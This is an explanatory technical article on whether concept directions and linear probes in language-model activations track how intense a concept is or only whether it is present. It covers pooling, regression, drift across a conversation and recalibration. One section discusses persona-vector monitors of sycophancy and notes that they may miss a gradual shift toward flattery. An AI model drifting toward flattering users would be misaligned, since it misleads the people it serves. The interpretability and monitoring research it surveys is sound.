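Texts need to be matched for length because projections are averaged over words. If "terrified" has a projection of 6 and every other word has a projection of 0, the average is 1 in a six-word sentence and 0.5 in a twelve-word one. Padding mild texts with neutral words would therefore produce a gradient unrelated to how strong the feeling is. Tagliabue and colleagues matched both length and style when they wrote 60 messages of praise, compassion and validation to compare with gaslighting. These messages averaged −0.03 on the pain direction, compared with −0.35 for neutral chats and +0.43 for harm to the model. Much of the rise from neutral chats to harm is therefore specific to harm, but about two fifths of it also appears when a user says something kind in the same style.

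When researchers can't rewrite existing texts, they can at least check how well length and wording predict the level. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) did this for questions graded by the kind of thinking they require, from recalling a fact to creating something new. Simple classifiers based on wording identified the level better than chance, but much less accurately than probes on the activations, which reached 90%.

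## When does a projection act like an on/off detector, and why?

Persona vectors are concept directions for a chatbot's character traits, such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 to monitor and control those traits. To build one, a researcher instructs a chat model to show the trait in some conversations and its opposite in others, then takes the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of replies.

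Pooling two types of prompt can inflate the correlation between a projection and how strongly the model's replies show the trait, as pooling the two parties did for the senators. If prompts that encourage sycophancy and prompts that discourage it are equally common and four within-type standard deviations apart on both measures, a correlation of only 0.2 within each type becomes 0.84 overall. Such a projection would detect an instruction to flatter the user, but it would be nearly useless for detecting a gradual shift toward flattery under an unchanged prompt, because that depends on the correlation within a prompt type.

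### Ten levels of a trait

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested the levels between the extremes. They built directions for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, Claude wrote ten system prompts (the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) at each of ten levels, from the extreme opposite of the trait to its most extreme form. The researchers tried each prompt with 20 questions and projected the activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the reply. A straight line fitted to the projections had an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits.

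This is good evidence against a simple switch. A straight line fitted to a noiseless switch halfway up the ten levels would have an R² of 0.76, and the best noiseless response with three values would reach 0.89. The evidence is weaker if each point is an average over many prompts, because prompts that switch at different levels can average out to a straight line.

Karny and colleagues also warn that their method may overstate how linear the response is if the prompts don't reliably match the requested levels. Three people scored 60 of the prompts, and their scores differed from the intended level by about one point on average.

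Even an R² of 0.90 leaves small changes hard to see. If it describes individual readings with even steps and normal noise, neighbouring levels are about 1.04 standard deviations apart, and the higher level gives the higher reading only 77% of the time. Real shifts may well be that small. In a simulation, messages designed to bring out a trait moved the scores by about 0.24 on average, which is roughly one level if the ten levels span a scale from −1 to 1. (A monitor that compares turns within one conversation may do better, since some of the noise comes from differences between prompts.)

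An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Neural Transparency* (2025), used five levels and a smaller model. The response was roughly linear for most traits but weak for hallucination, so a method that works for one trait may not work for another.

### Poles made only of extremes

A persona vector is built from the difference between two extremes of a trait. For empathy, *Neural Transparency* uses one prompt that calls for deep understanding and compassion, and another that tells the model to dismiss the person's feelings as irrelevant. The difference includes everything that changes between the extremes, and something that changes abruptly can dominate it.

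As a toy example, imagine a model that represents fear by degrees in one dimension and emergencies in another. The emergency dimension is 0 for the three lowest levels of fear and 8 for the two highest. The difference between the top and bottom levels is (4, 8), which gives these projections:

| Level | Fear dimension | Emergency dimension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
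| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8.94 |

The step from level 2 to level 3 makes up 85% of the rise, even though the model has a perfectly graded dimension for fear.

A researcher can detect this by computing the difference in means between each pair of neighbouring levels and its cosine with the full direction. In the example, the cosine is 0.94 for the step from 2 to 3 and 0.45 for each of the other steps. The neutral sentences that lie off the sentiment axis show that steps point in different directions in real models too.

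A direction built from the extremes of a concept can track its intensity. Karny and colleagues built their directions from opposite instructions, and the projections still rose across ten levels. The projection may act like an on/off detector if some other feature is present at one extreme and absent at the other, because the direction can pick up that feature instead.

### Classifiers gain nothing from order within a class

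A direction can also come from a probe trained to tell two classes apart. Logistic regression, the most common kind, gives each text a score $m$, positive if the text is on the correct side of the boundary, and minimises the sum of

$$L(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

If a mildly fearful text scores 5 and a terrified one scores 7, their total loss is 0.0076. Swapping the two scores leaves the total unchanged, so minimizing the loss does not favor the correct order. Giving both texts a score of 6 lowers the total to 0.0050. For a given average score, the loss is therefore lowest when mild and extreme texts score the same.

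Classifiers fitted by least squares have a stronger tendency to act like on/off detectors. The fit penalizes any deviation from a score of +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, so a positive text that scores 2 is penalized as much as one that scores 0. With thousands of dimensions, a probe may be able to combine features so that differences within a class cancel out.

The simplest check is to compute a difference-in-means direction from the same texts. If projections onto it correlate with intensity within the positive class much better than projections onto the probe's direction do, training the probe as a classifier has probably made it less sensitive to intensity.

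Classification accuracy can't reveal the problem because it quickly reaches its ceiling. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes for 164 concepts on a language model at different stages of its training. The probes' median accuracy was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the last. Their median margin, a continuous measure of the separation between the two classes, still changed, from 13.8 early on to 16.5 later and 14.8 at the end. But the margin also compares only the two classes, so it can grow without the probe getting better at ordering texts within each class.

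Converting scores to probabilities flattens them further. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether ambition, envy, democracy or investigation was present. They passed the scores through a sigmoid, which maps them to between 0 and 1, and counted anything above 0.5 as present. Scores of 3, 6 and 9 become 0.953, 0.998 and 0.9999, so even a perfectly graded score looks on/off when plotted as a probability. Plotting the scores before the sigmoid avoids this.

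Abdelwahab and colleagues then followed the probes word by word through stories in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs contained the concept. They describe the concepts as waxing and waning. In one example, the output for ambition rises above 0.5 when new words imply ambition and falls again afterwards. This is useful for locating a concept in a text, but it doesn't show whether wanting to rule the world scores higher than wanting a promotion, because the training labels and the story labels record only whether the concept is present.

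### Reading after the model has picked a category

Sometimes the activation itself barely changes with the concept's intensity, because the model has already converted that intensity into a binary decision. Refusal is one example, and a yes-or-no question can have the same effect. After "Is this review positive? Answer:", the right next word is "yes" whether the review is mildly positive or ecstatic, so the activation at the final token doesn't need to encode how positive it is.

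A prompt's instructions can greatly affect how well the last token reflects order. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained linear probes to predict ordered labels in models that process images and text. On one dataset, the last-token rank correlation was about 0.26–0.37 with a neutral prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that specified the scale and the answer format. On another, it rose from 0.55–0.59 to 0.77–0.84. These probes learned from ordered labels, unlike a direction built from two poles, but a weak signal at the last token is a problem for both.

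If the projection is flat at the last token, it's worth trying other tokens, layers and prompts before concluding that the model doesn't represent how intense the concept is. If the projection rises steadily with intensity when measured at the end of the text, but jumps when measured just before the answer, the model has probably sorted the input into a category between those two positions.

Language models' ratings of emotional situations may depend more on emotion categories than people's ratings do. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 people and eight language models rated 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions on 17 scales, such as pleasantness and effort. The models' ratings varied less than people's across situations with the same emotion and more between situations with different emotions. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the task's framing or gave the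 models demographic personas.

This would make sense if models represented "sad" as a single state with little variation in intensity. But the evidence is indirect, because the study examines the models' answers and explicitly doesn't treat them as a measure of activations. A model could represent fine differences between sad situations and still give stock answers. The prompts also named the emotion ("and you felt" followed by the emotion word), which may have encouraged typical answers. And the scales measured how people appraise a situation, not how intense the emotion was.

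### Pooling and the mixed-paragraph test

The next choice is how to combine many tokens into one score. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested this with sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled each sentence for whether it discussed an environmental, social or governance topic. The researchers trained probes on these labels, then assembled 30 ten-sentence paragraphs for each possible number of on-topic sentences, from 0 to 10. They computed the rank correlation between the number of on-topic sentences and the paragraph's score for three topics in four language models.

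They compared a probe on the average of all tokens' activations with one that used whichever pooling method had the best accuracy on single sentences. They also tested concept directions extracted from a nonlinear classifier called a Recursive Feature Machine, averaging the scores from five directions. The ranges below cover all 12 combinations of topic and model:

| Score | All paragraphs | Excluding 0 and 10 |
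|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.82–0.93 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Probe with the most accurate pooling | 0.61–0.89 | 0.50–0.83 |
| Recursive Feature Machine directions | 0.41–0.83 | 0.15–0.79 |

For comparison, a noisy on/off detector whose output changes between five and six sentences would have a rank correlation of about 0.75 in either column. Only the averaging probe has a higher correlation than that in every combination.

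Choosing a pooling method by its accuracy made the scores worse at tracking quantity. For environmental texts, last-token pooling was the most accurate method on the validation sentences in all four models. But the last-token probe's scores correlated with the number of environmental sentences at only 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for the averaging probe. Both probes used the same prompts, which asked whether the text had environmental content and ended by requesting an answer. The correct answer is "yes" whether a paragraph has five environmental sentences or ten, so the last token may have lost some of the difference.

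The mismatch was largest in Gemma-4-31B-it, where Recursive Feature Machine directions separated environmental sentences from others with an AUC of 0.98. Their correlation with the number of environmental sentences was only 0.15 once the all-or-nothing paragraphs were excluded. In Qwen-3-8B, the same method had a lower AUC (0.91) but a much higher correlation (0.61).

However, mixed paragraphs test how much of the text expresses the concept, not how intensely. Even if each sentence's signal were either on (1) or off (0), a ten-sentence paragraph with three "on" sentences would average 0.3 and one with seven would average 0.7. Hazenoot and colleagues say that validating the score as a measure of degree would require human ratings of degree, which the available datasets lack.

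Averages also mix up quantity and intensity. Suppose a neutral sentence scores 0, a mildly frightening one 1 and an extreme one 10:

| Paragraph | Average | Highest score | Share of sentences above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme sentence, nine neutral | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Ten mild sentences | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Five mild sentences, five neutral | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten extreme sentences | 10 | 10 | 100% |

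Averaging projections over a long text can make a graded response look flat when the intensity is concentrated in a small part of the text. Suppose a sentence scores 10 for extreme fear, 1 for mild unease, and 0 for neither. "There is a man with a knife in my kitchen" followed by nine sentences about the weather then averages 1, the same as ten sentences of mild unease. If the first sentence were only mild, the average would fall to 0.1, and noise could easily hide that difference.

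Reporting the highest score and the share of sentences above zero distinguishes the first two paragraphs in the table. It also helps to add neutral sentences to a text and measure how much its score falls.

### The few highest-scoring tokens

Averaging is especially risky if only a few tokens carry a clear signal. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, projected individual tokens onto concept directions and compared tokens inside passages that expressed the concept with tokens from texts without it. Most scores overlapped. Even at the best layer, on average only about 40% of the tokens inside the concept scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens outside it. (That figure is for images, where a token is a small patch.)

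For most concepts, detection worked best when only the highest-scoring 5–10% of tokens inside the concept passed the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues therefore scored each text by its highest-scoring token. On a version of the GoEmotions collection, this gave an F1 score of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for averaging the tokens and 0.21 for using the last one. On a set of essays, the F1 scores were 0.64, 0.51 and 0.42.

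This is consistent with the company-report results, because detecting a concept and counting how many sentences contain it are different tasks. One high-scoring token is enough to show that a text contains joy, but the maximum doesn't measure how much of the text is joyful, since a second joyful sentence changes it only by scoring higher. Goldberg and colleagues also used a different method. They took the highest token score, while max pooling in Hazenoot and colleagues' study took the highest value in each activation dimension, possibly from different tokens, before applying the probe.

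The highest token score is a promising measure of intensity because neutral sentences don't dilute it. But Goldberg and colleagues tested only whether it detects a concept, not whether it is higher for ecstasy than for contentment. The highest score also tends to rise with text length. If token scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would average about 1.5 in a text of 10 tokens and 2.5 in a text of 100. A long neutral text could therefore score higher than a short, mildly joyful one, so texts need to be the same length for this readout too.

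The study also offers a theory of why a few tokens stand out. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses components called attention heads to pass information between tokens. Goldberg and colleagues analysed a simplified head that reads and writes along one concept direction. If token $i$ has a projection of $s_i$, the head updates it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

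where $\lambda$ is positive and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. For a token with a positive projection, the weights are largest for the tokens with the highest projections. High-scoring tokens therefore draw more on other high-scoring tokens, and under suitable conditions the gaps at the top grow faster than those lower down. Two words that differ only modestly in intensity could end up far apart, which would make a gradual scale look more like a switch.

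If the process continues long enough, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and all the high-scoring tokens receive almost the same update. The differences between their projections remain, but shrink relative to the projections themselves. For example, projections of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 2, but after both gain 20, the ratio is only 1.09. Words for mild and extreme fear in the same text could then have projections that differ by only a small percentage.

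Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models usually have too few layers to reach this stage. The theory also concerns tokens in the same text, so it doesn't predict that separate mild and extreme texts will converge. Researchers can look for either effect by plotting the projections of mild, strong and extreme words at each layer, using texts that contain one such word and texts that contain several.

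### Drift over a conversation

The meaning of a direction, fixed in the cases so far, can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, using Gemma 3 27B's activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. They then asked new questions at different points in a conversation. After the user announced "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, false answers projected further towards the "true" side than true ones did. A direction for ethical against unethical answers flipped in the same way.

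One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give instead of which one was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data, so that the direction had to separate truth from expected behaviour. Projections onto the new direction still flipped in longer conversations, but only for questions related to the conversation's topic. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the projections flipped for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but changed little for basic science questions.

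Replaying a script from another source had similar effects to a conversation the model wrote itself. Science-fiction stories that the prompt clearly presented as stories caused much less change. When two copies of a model argued in the script about whether they were conscious, the projections swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. The researchers think the representations change to fit a role while the model's underlying knowledge stays the same. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in one with 4 billion. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites several other studies in which representations reorganise as context builds up.

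These experiments used true and false answers rather than degrees of a concept, but the same problem could affect a measure of intensity. A projection's starting level and slope might change from one turn to the next, just as they might differ between types of harm. If the starting level rose from 0 at the first turn to 1 at the twentieth, while the slope fell from 1 to 0.5, a projection of 3 would mean an intensity of 3 at the first turn and 4 at the twentieth. A slope near zero would make a graded direction look unresponsive, and a negative slope would give more intense inputs lower projections, reversing the order as happened with the true and false answers.

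Drift may explain one case in Karny and colleagues' study. A participant asked a role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The replies read as supportive, but the empathy projection was negative at every turn, averaging −0.38. The researchers count this as the participant's error, but they had validated the direction on single questions following a system prompt, so its meaning may have shifted during the conversation. Human ratings of the individual replies would help show whether the participant or the projection was wrong.

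To detect drift, researchers can insert the same set of graded texts at several points in a conversation and check whether the texts' projections change. The texts should be about the conversation's topic, because Lampinen and colleagues found that projections flipped for relevant questions but stayed stable for general ones. To test a monitor on a long conversation about someone's debts, for example, researchers could insert texts about mild and severe money worries at turns 1, 10 and 20.

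## Can a direction be fitted to degree instead of presence?

Researchers with graded ratings can use them to build the direction as well as to test it. The usual method is regression, which finds the weights that best predict each text's rating from its activation. Giving an uneasy text and a terrified one the same score makes a regression less accurate, but not a classifier, which only has to detect that fear is present.

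### Ridge regression

Let $h_i$ be the activation for text $i$ and $y_i$ its rating, both measured from their averages. Ridge regression chooses the direction $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. An activation often has more dimensions than there are rated texts, so without the penalty the regression could fit almost any ratings, even random ones. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by checking predictions on held-out texts. Sun and colleagues used this method to find their valence and arousal directions.

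If the activations are the rows of a matrix $H$, the solution is

$$\theta = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$$

The factor $H^\top y$ measures how strongly each dimension rises with the rating. With only two ratings, it points in the same direction as the difference in means. The inverse matrix then gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons, and it stops two dimensions that rise together from counting twice. A very large $\lambda$ removes these corrections.

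Graded ratings may not help without the correction. In the last section's toy model, fear rose evenly in one dimension, while an emergency dimension jumped between levels 2 and 3. The table shows how much of the projection's total rise comes from the step between those levels. If the projection rose evenly, that step would account for 25%.

| Direction | Share of the rise between levels 2 and 3 |
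|---|---|
| Difference between the two extremes | 85% |
| Ridge regression, very large $\lambda$ | 87% |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 1$ | 39% |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 0$ | 25% |

This result depends on the toy model having no noise. If the fear dimension were noisy, the regression would again put weight on the emergency dimension, because emergencies help predict the rating.

The correction can make a large difference in real models. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At the same layer, difference in means separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.715, while a logistic regression probe reached 0.945 (0.935 in cross-validation). Both methods used only party labels, so graded ratings can't explain the gap. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship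 has several dimensions in the model. But the probe's scores are also projections onto a single direction, so the probe may just be better at cancelling out unrelated variation.

### Political ideology in attention heads

The best-known attempt to fit a direction to degree is Kim, Evans and Schein's *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). They used DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists compute from legislators' votes, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For each of 552 people (the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president), they wrote a prompt that asked for a statement by that person and ended with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

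They fitted a separate ridge regression to the output of each of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 attention heads. They trained each regression on half of the politicians and used it to predict the scores of the other half. They also averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads. To test whether the directions applied beyond politicians, they then used these 32 regressions, without refitting, on prompts that named one of 400 US news outlets. Politically balanced panels had rated the outlets from left to right.

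| Model | Best head | 32 best heads | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

All of these are rank correlations. Nonlinear probes did about equally well, at 0.838 to 0.872. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best head still reached about 0.15, roughly what the best of a thousand chance results should give.

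The probes performed less well outside the United States. Across 411 political parties in other countries, the Llama-2 probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.531 with a left–right score based on party manifestos. The correlation was above 0.9 for parties in New Zealand and Australia but negative in some other countries.

### Ideology or party?

Kim and colleagues report no correlations within a party, so part of their result could come from telling Democrats from Republicans. The overall figures do allow a rough estimate. If the parties are equally large and don't overlap on either measure, the overall rank correlation is

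$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,\rho_w$$

where $\rho_w$ is the correlation within each party. The best heads' figures then imply a $\rho_w$ of about 0.38 to 0.44, and the averages of 32 heads imply 0.46 to 0.54. If a probe puts some politicians on the wrong side, $\rho_w$ would have to be higher to reach the same total. The probes therefore probably do order politicians within parties, though only moderately well.

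In another check, they cubed the ideology scores, which keeps the order but stretches the extremes, and fitted new probes. The rank correlations hardly changed, but the share of variation that the best heads explained fell from about 0.82 to 0.61. A probe that used only each politician's party would show a similar fall, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the activations follow the original scale. If the parties' averages are six within-party standard deviations apart and scores within each party are normally distributed, predicting the party's average for each politician explains 90% of the variation in the original scores and 55% in the cubed ones.

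O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, show why it is worth looking at each party separately. They had GPT-3.5 score senators' ideology and, separately, the senators' tweets. The two sets of scores matched closely among Democrats but not among Republicans, until the researchers told the model to explain its reasoning before scoring a tweet. (These scores are the model's answers, not projections.)

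The input in the probing experiments is also little more than a name. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiments on Llama-2 and two newer models and found best-head correlations of 0.833 to 0.881. As a control, Nourji asked the models only to reverse the letters of the same names. New probes fitted to these activations still reached 0.682 to 0.771. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from information the model has stored about a person, which may include their party. Probes reached only 0.415 to 0.667 for members of the European Parliament, who belong to several political groups and about whom the models probably store less information.

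A probe that gives graded responses to politicians' names may not give graded responses to how conservative a text is. Kim and colleagues applied a probe to essays word by word, and passages for and against abortion rights scored on the expected sides. But they judged this by eye and didn't compare mild statements with strong ones from the same side.

A regression fitted to graded ratings can still mainly capture the difference between groups, as Barenholtz's first probe for places seems to have done. The same could happen with fear if the ratings vary mostly between calm and frightening texts. One remedy is to fit the direction only to texts that people agree are frightening, rated from mild to extreme. Another is to subtract each group's average from both the activations and the ratings before fitting, which is close to what Barenholtz did for the second, more successful probe.

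### A direction for intensity itself

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for a direction that stands for intensity in general. They started from scales of adjectives such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous", put every adjective on a scale into the same ten sentences, and recorded BERT's activations for it. Subtracting the mildest adjective from the most extreme one should remove what they share, in this case beauty, and leave the difference in intensity. Averaging over a set of scales $S$ gives the direction

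$$u = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \left( h_{\text{extreme}}^{(s)} - h_{\text{mild}}^{(s)} \right)$$

They ranked the adjectives on a new scale by their cosine with $u$. Dot products gave very similar results. They had three collections of scales (DeMelo, Crowd and Wilkinson) and always tested the direction on a different collection from the one they built it on. They also dropped any scale from the building set if its mildest or most extreme adjective appeared in the test set.

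Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, repeated the test on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have about three times as many parameters as the original BERT model. They also tried putting all the adjectives on a scale into one input, in random orders, so that the model could compare them. The table shows the share of adjective pairs that each method put in the right order:

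| Method | DeMelo (548 pairs) | Crowd (330 pairs) | Wilkinson (61 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer word counted as stronger | 58% | 61% | 75% |
| Static word embedding | 63% | 66% | 80% |
| BERT-base, original method | 65% | 74% | 92% |
| BERT-large, adjectives together | 67% | 73% | 90% |
| RoBERTa-large, adjectives together | 66% | 75% | 93% |

The results for the embedding and the language models use the best source collection, and those for the language models also use the best layer, so they slightly overstate performance. Scores on the DeMelo set are low partly because 44% of its scales contain ties, which a continuous score almost never reproduces. Model size made no consistent difference. On the Wilkinson set, BERT-base scored 97% and BERT-large 90% when both were given the adjectives together, a difference of only four pairs.

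Lin and colleagues couldn't read GPT-4's activations, so they tested whether it chose phrases such as "good but not awesome" over reversed ones such as "awesome but not good". GPT-4 scored 67%, 74% and 85% on the three sets. These scores show that it can distinguish intensity to some extent, but not whether it has an intensity direction.

These studies make the comparison that was missing for sentiment, at least for single words. Each scale contains only positive words, such as "good" to "awesome", or only negative ones, such as "bad" to "horrible", so knowing whether a word is positive doesn't help to rank it. A direction built only from "awesome" minus "good" ranked 65% of DeMelo pairs and 71% of Crowd pairs correctly. If this direction only pointed towards positive words, it would rank the negative scales in reverse. Its accuracy on DeMelo would then be about 50% at best, because DeMelo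 has almost equal numbers of positive and negative adjectives.

The direction that Garí Soler and Apidianaki call a pure and general representation of intensity may also encode word rarity, so "pure" is too strong. They subtract the mildest adjective on a scale from the most extreme one, and on 75% of the scales the mildest is the more common of the two. Testing the direction only on pairs where the stronger word is more common would show how much this matters.

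### Intensity shared between concepts

If models have a shared intensity direction, a concept's own direction may track intensity only because it contains some of the shared one. Suppose a text that expresses concept $c$ with intensity $s$ has the activation

$$h = b + v_c + s\,u$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, $v_c$ is the same for every text with the concept, and $u$ has length one. If the frightening texts used to build a fear direction have an average intensity of 2, the difference between them and neutral texts is $v_{\text{fear}} + 2u$. The direction therefore includes $u$, even though no one used graded ratings.

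Let $v_{\text{fear}}$ have length 3 and be at a right angle to $u$. Measured from a neutral text, mild fear ($s = 1$) then projects to 3.1 and extreme fear ($s = 4$) to 4.7. The projection therefore rises with the intensity of fear, but a text about extreme joy also projects to 2.2 if joy's own component is at a right angle to fear's, which is closer to the value for mild fear than to the neutral text's 0.

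A researcher can test for this by removing the shared part from the fear direction:

$$d' = d - (d \cdot u)\,u$$

If the projections of graded fear texts rise along $d$ but not along $d'$, the gradient came from the shared intensity direction. It would then make sense to use $d'$ to tell which emotion a text expresses and $u$ to tell how strong it is. This wouldn't work for a text like "I'm overjoyed about the job and slightly nervous about the move", because one number can't give the intensity of both emotions.

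The evidence for $u$ comes from adjectives in fairly small models, so it's unclear whether $u$ also tracks how intense a described situation is. For example, "The waterfall is 2 metres away" is more frightening than "The waterfall is 400 metres away", but neither sentence contains an extreme adjective.

### What a good fit can hide

A regression uses anything that helps predict the ratings. On the Facebook posts, a regression for arousal would probably rely heavily on exclamation marks. Testing on held-out texts from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because exclamation marks help predict the ratings there too.

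*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) gives an example of a fit to degree that transferred poorly, though it used word counts instead of activations. A regression on pairs of words in congressional speeches predicted the ideology scores of held-out legislators with a correlation of 0.849, but the correlation was only 0.225 on television news segments that people had rated for slant. A direction fitted to ratings therefore needs testing on texts from another source, ideally including texts that reverse the obvious correlations, such as the waterfall sentences.

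Graded ratings are also hard to collect in large numbers. Each ideology probe fitted only 128 weights to ratings of about 276 politicians, because a single head's output is much smaller than a full activation. The fear set described earlier has 50 texts, far too few to fit several thousand weights without strong regularization. With so few ratings, it's probably better to reduce the activations to a handful of principal components first, as Sun and colleagues did, or to use difference in means and keep the ratings for testing.

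The fitted direction may also be one that the model doesn't use. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) checked for this in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*. Fitting concept directions to measurements goes back at least to their paper. They studied a network that classifies images of breast tissue as tumour or not. Pathologists look at the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei, which vary by degree, so the researchers used least squares to find the direction in which each of these measurements increases.

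They then calculated how much the network's output $f$ changes with a small step along the direction $v$:

$$S = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h} \cdot v$$

A value near zero means the step makes little difference to the output. Steps towards higher contrast, a measure of texture, tended to raise the predicted probability of a tumour. The quality of the fit for another measurement, the Euler coefficient, varied widely between runs and was close to zero on average. Graziani and colleagues suspected that the direction for this measurement was essentially random.

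Some of the ideology directions fail a similar test. In Llama-2, steering with heads in the earlier layers changed the slant of the model's essays (a correlation of 0.54 between steering strength and slant), but steering with heads in layers 22 to 32 had almost no effect, even though one of the ten most accurate heads is in layer 26 of 32. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered three models with ridge directions and asked them whether political statements leaned liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 to the right made it label more statements as liberal. Steering Llama-3.1 to the right usually made it label more of them as conservative, although ideology probes fit both models about equally well. Steering had less effect on simulated votes than on these labels.

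Someone who only wants to rank texts by fear can use any direction that ranks new texts correctly, whether or not the model uses it. But a good fit doesn't show that the model represents degrees of fear along that direction. It also doesn't show that the ordinary fear direction, built from two poles, tracks intensity, because the regression might use information that the ordinary direction misses.

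### Recalibration can't restore a missing order

An easier approach, recalibration, keeps the original direction and adjusts its scores by passing each projection $p$ through a function $g$ fitted to human ratings. The function is usually monotonic, meaning that a higher projection never gets a lower score. It might be a sigmoid or a curve fitted by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting monotonic function.

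Recalibration can correct uneven spacing. For example, taking base-2 logarithms turns projections of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 into 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

It can't correct the order. If text A projects lower than text B, then $g(p_A)$ can't be higher than $g(p_B)$, even if A is the more frightening text. A strictly increasing function therefore leaves the rank correlation and every AUC exactly as they were. Isotonic regression can also produce ties, as in this example:

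| Text | Rating | Projection | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fear | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Strong fear | 2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Extreme fear | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |

The best non-decreasing curve gives all three texts their average rating. A curve that could also decrease could order these three correctly, but only by overfitting. If a projection rises from mild to strong fear and then falls back for extreme fear, mild and extreme texts can have the same projection. No function of that projection alone can then distinguish them, so the researcher needs a second direction.

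Recalibration can hide an on/off response. Suppose a detector gives one value for all calm texts and another for all frightening ones, and people rate the two groups 1 and 7 out of 10 on average. After recalibration, the detector gives every frightening text a 7. The scores look like ratings and match the average rating for each group, but they don't distinguish a text about a creaking stair from one about a house on fire.
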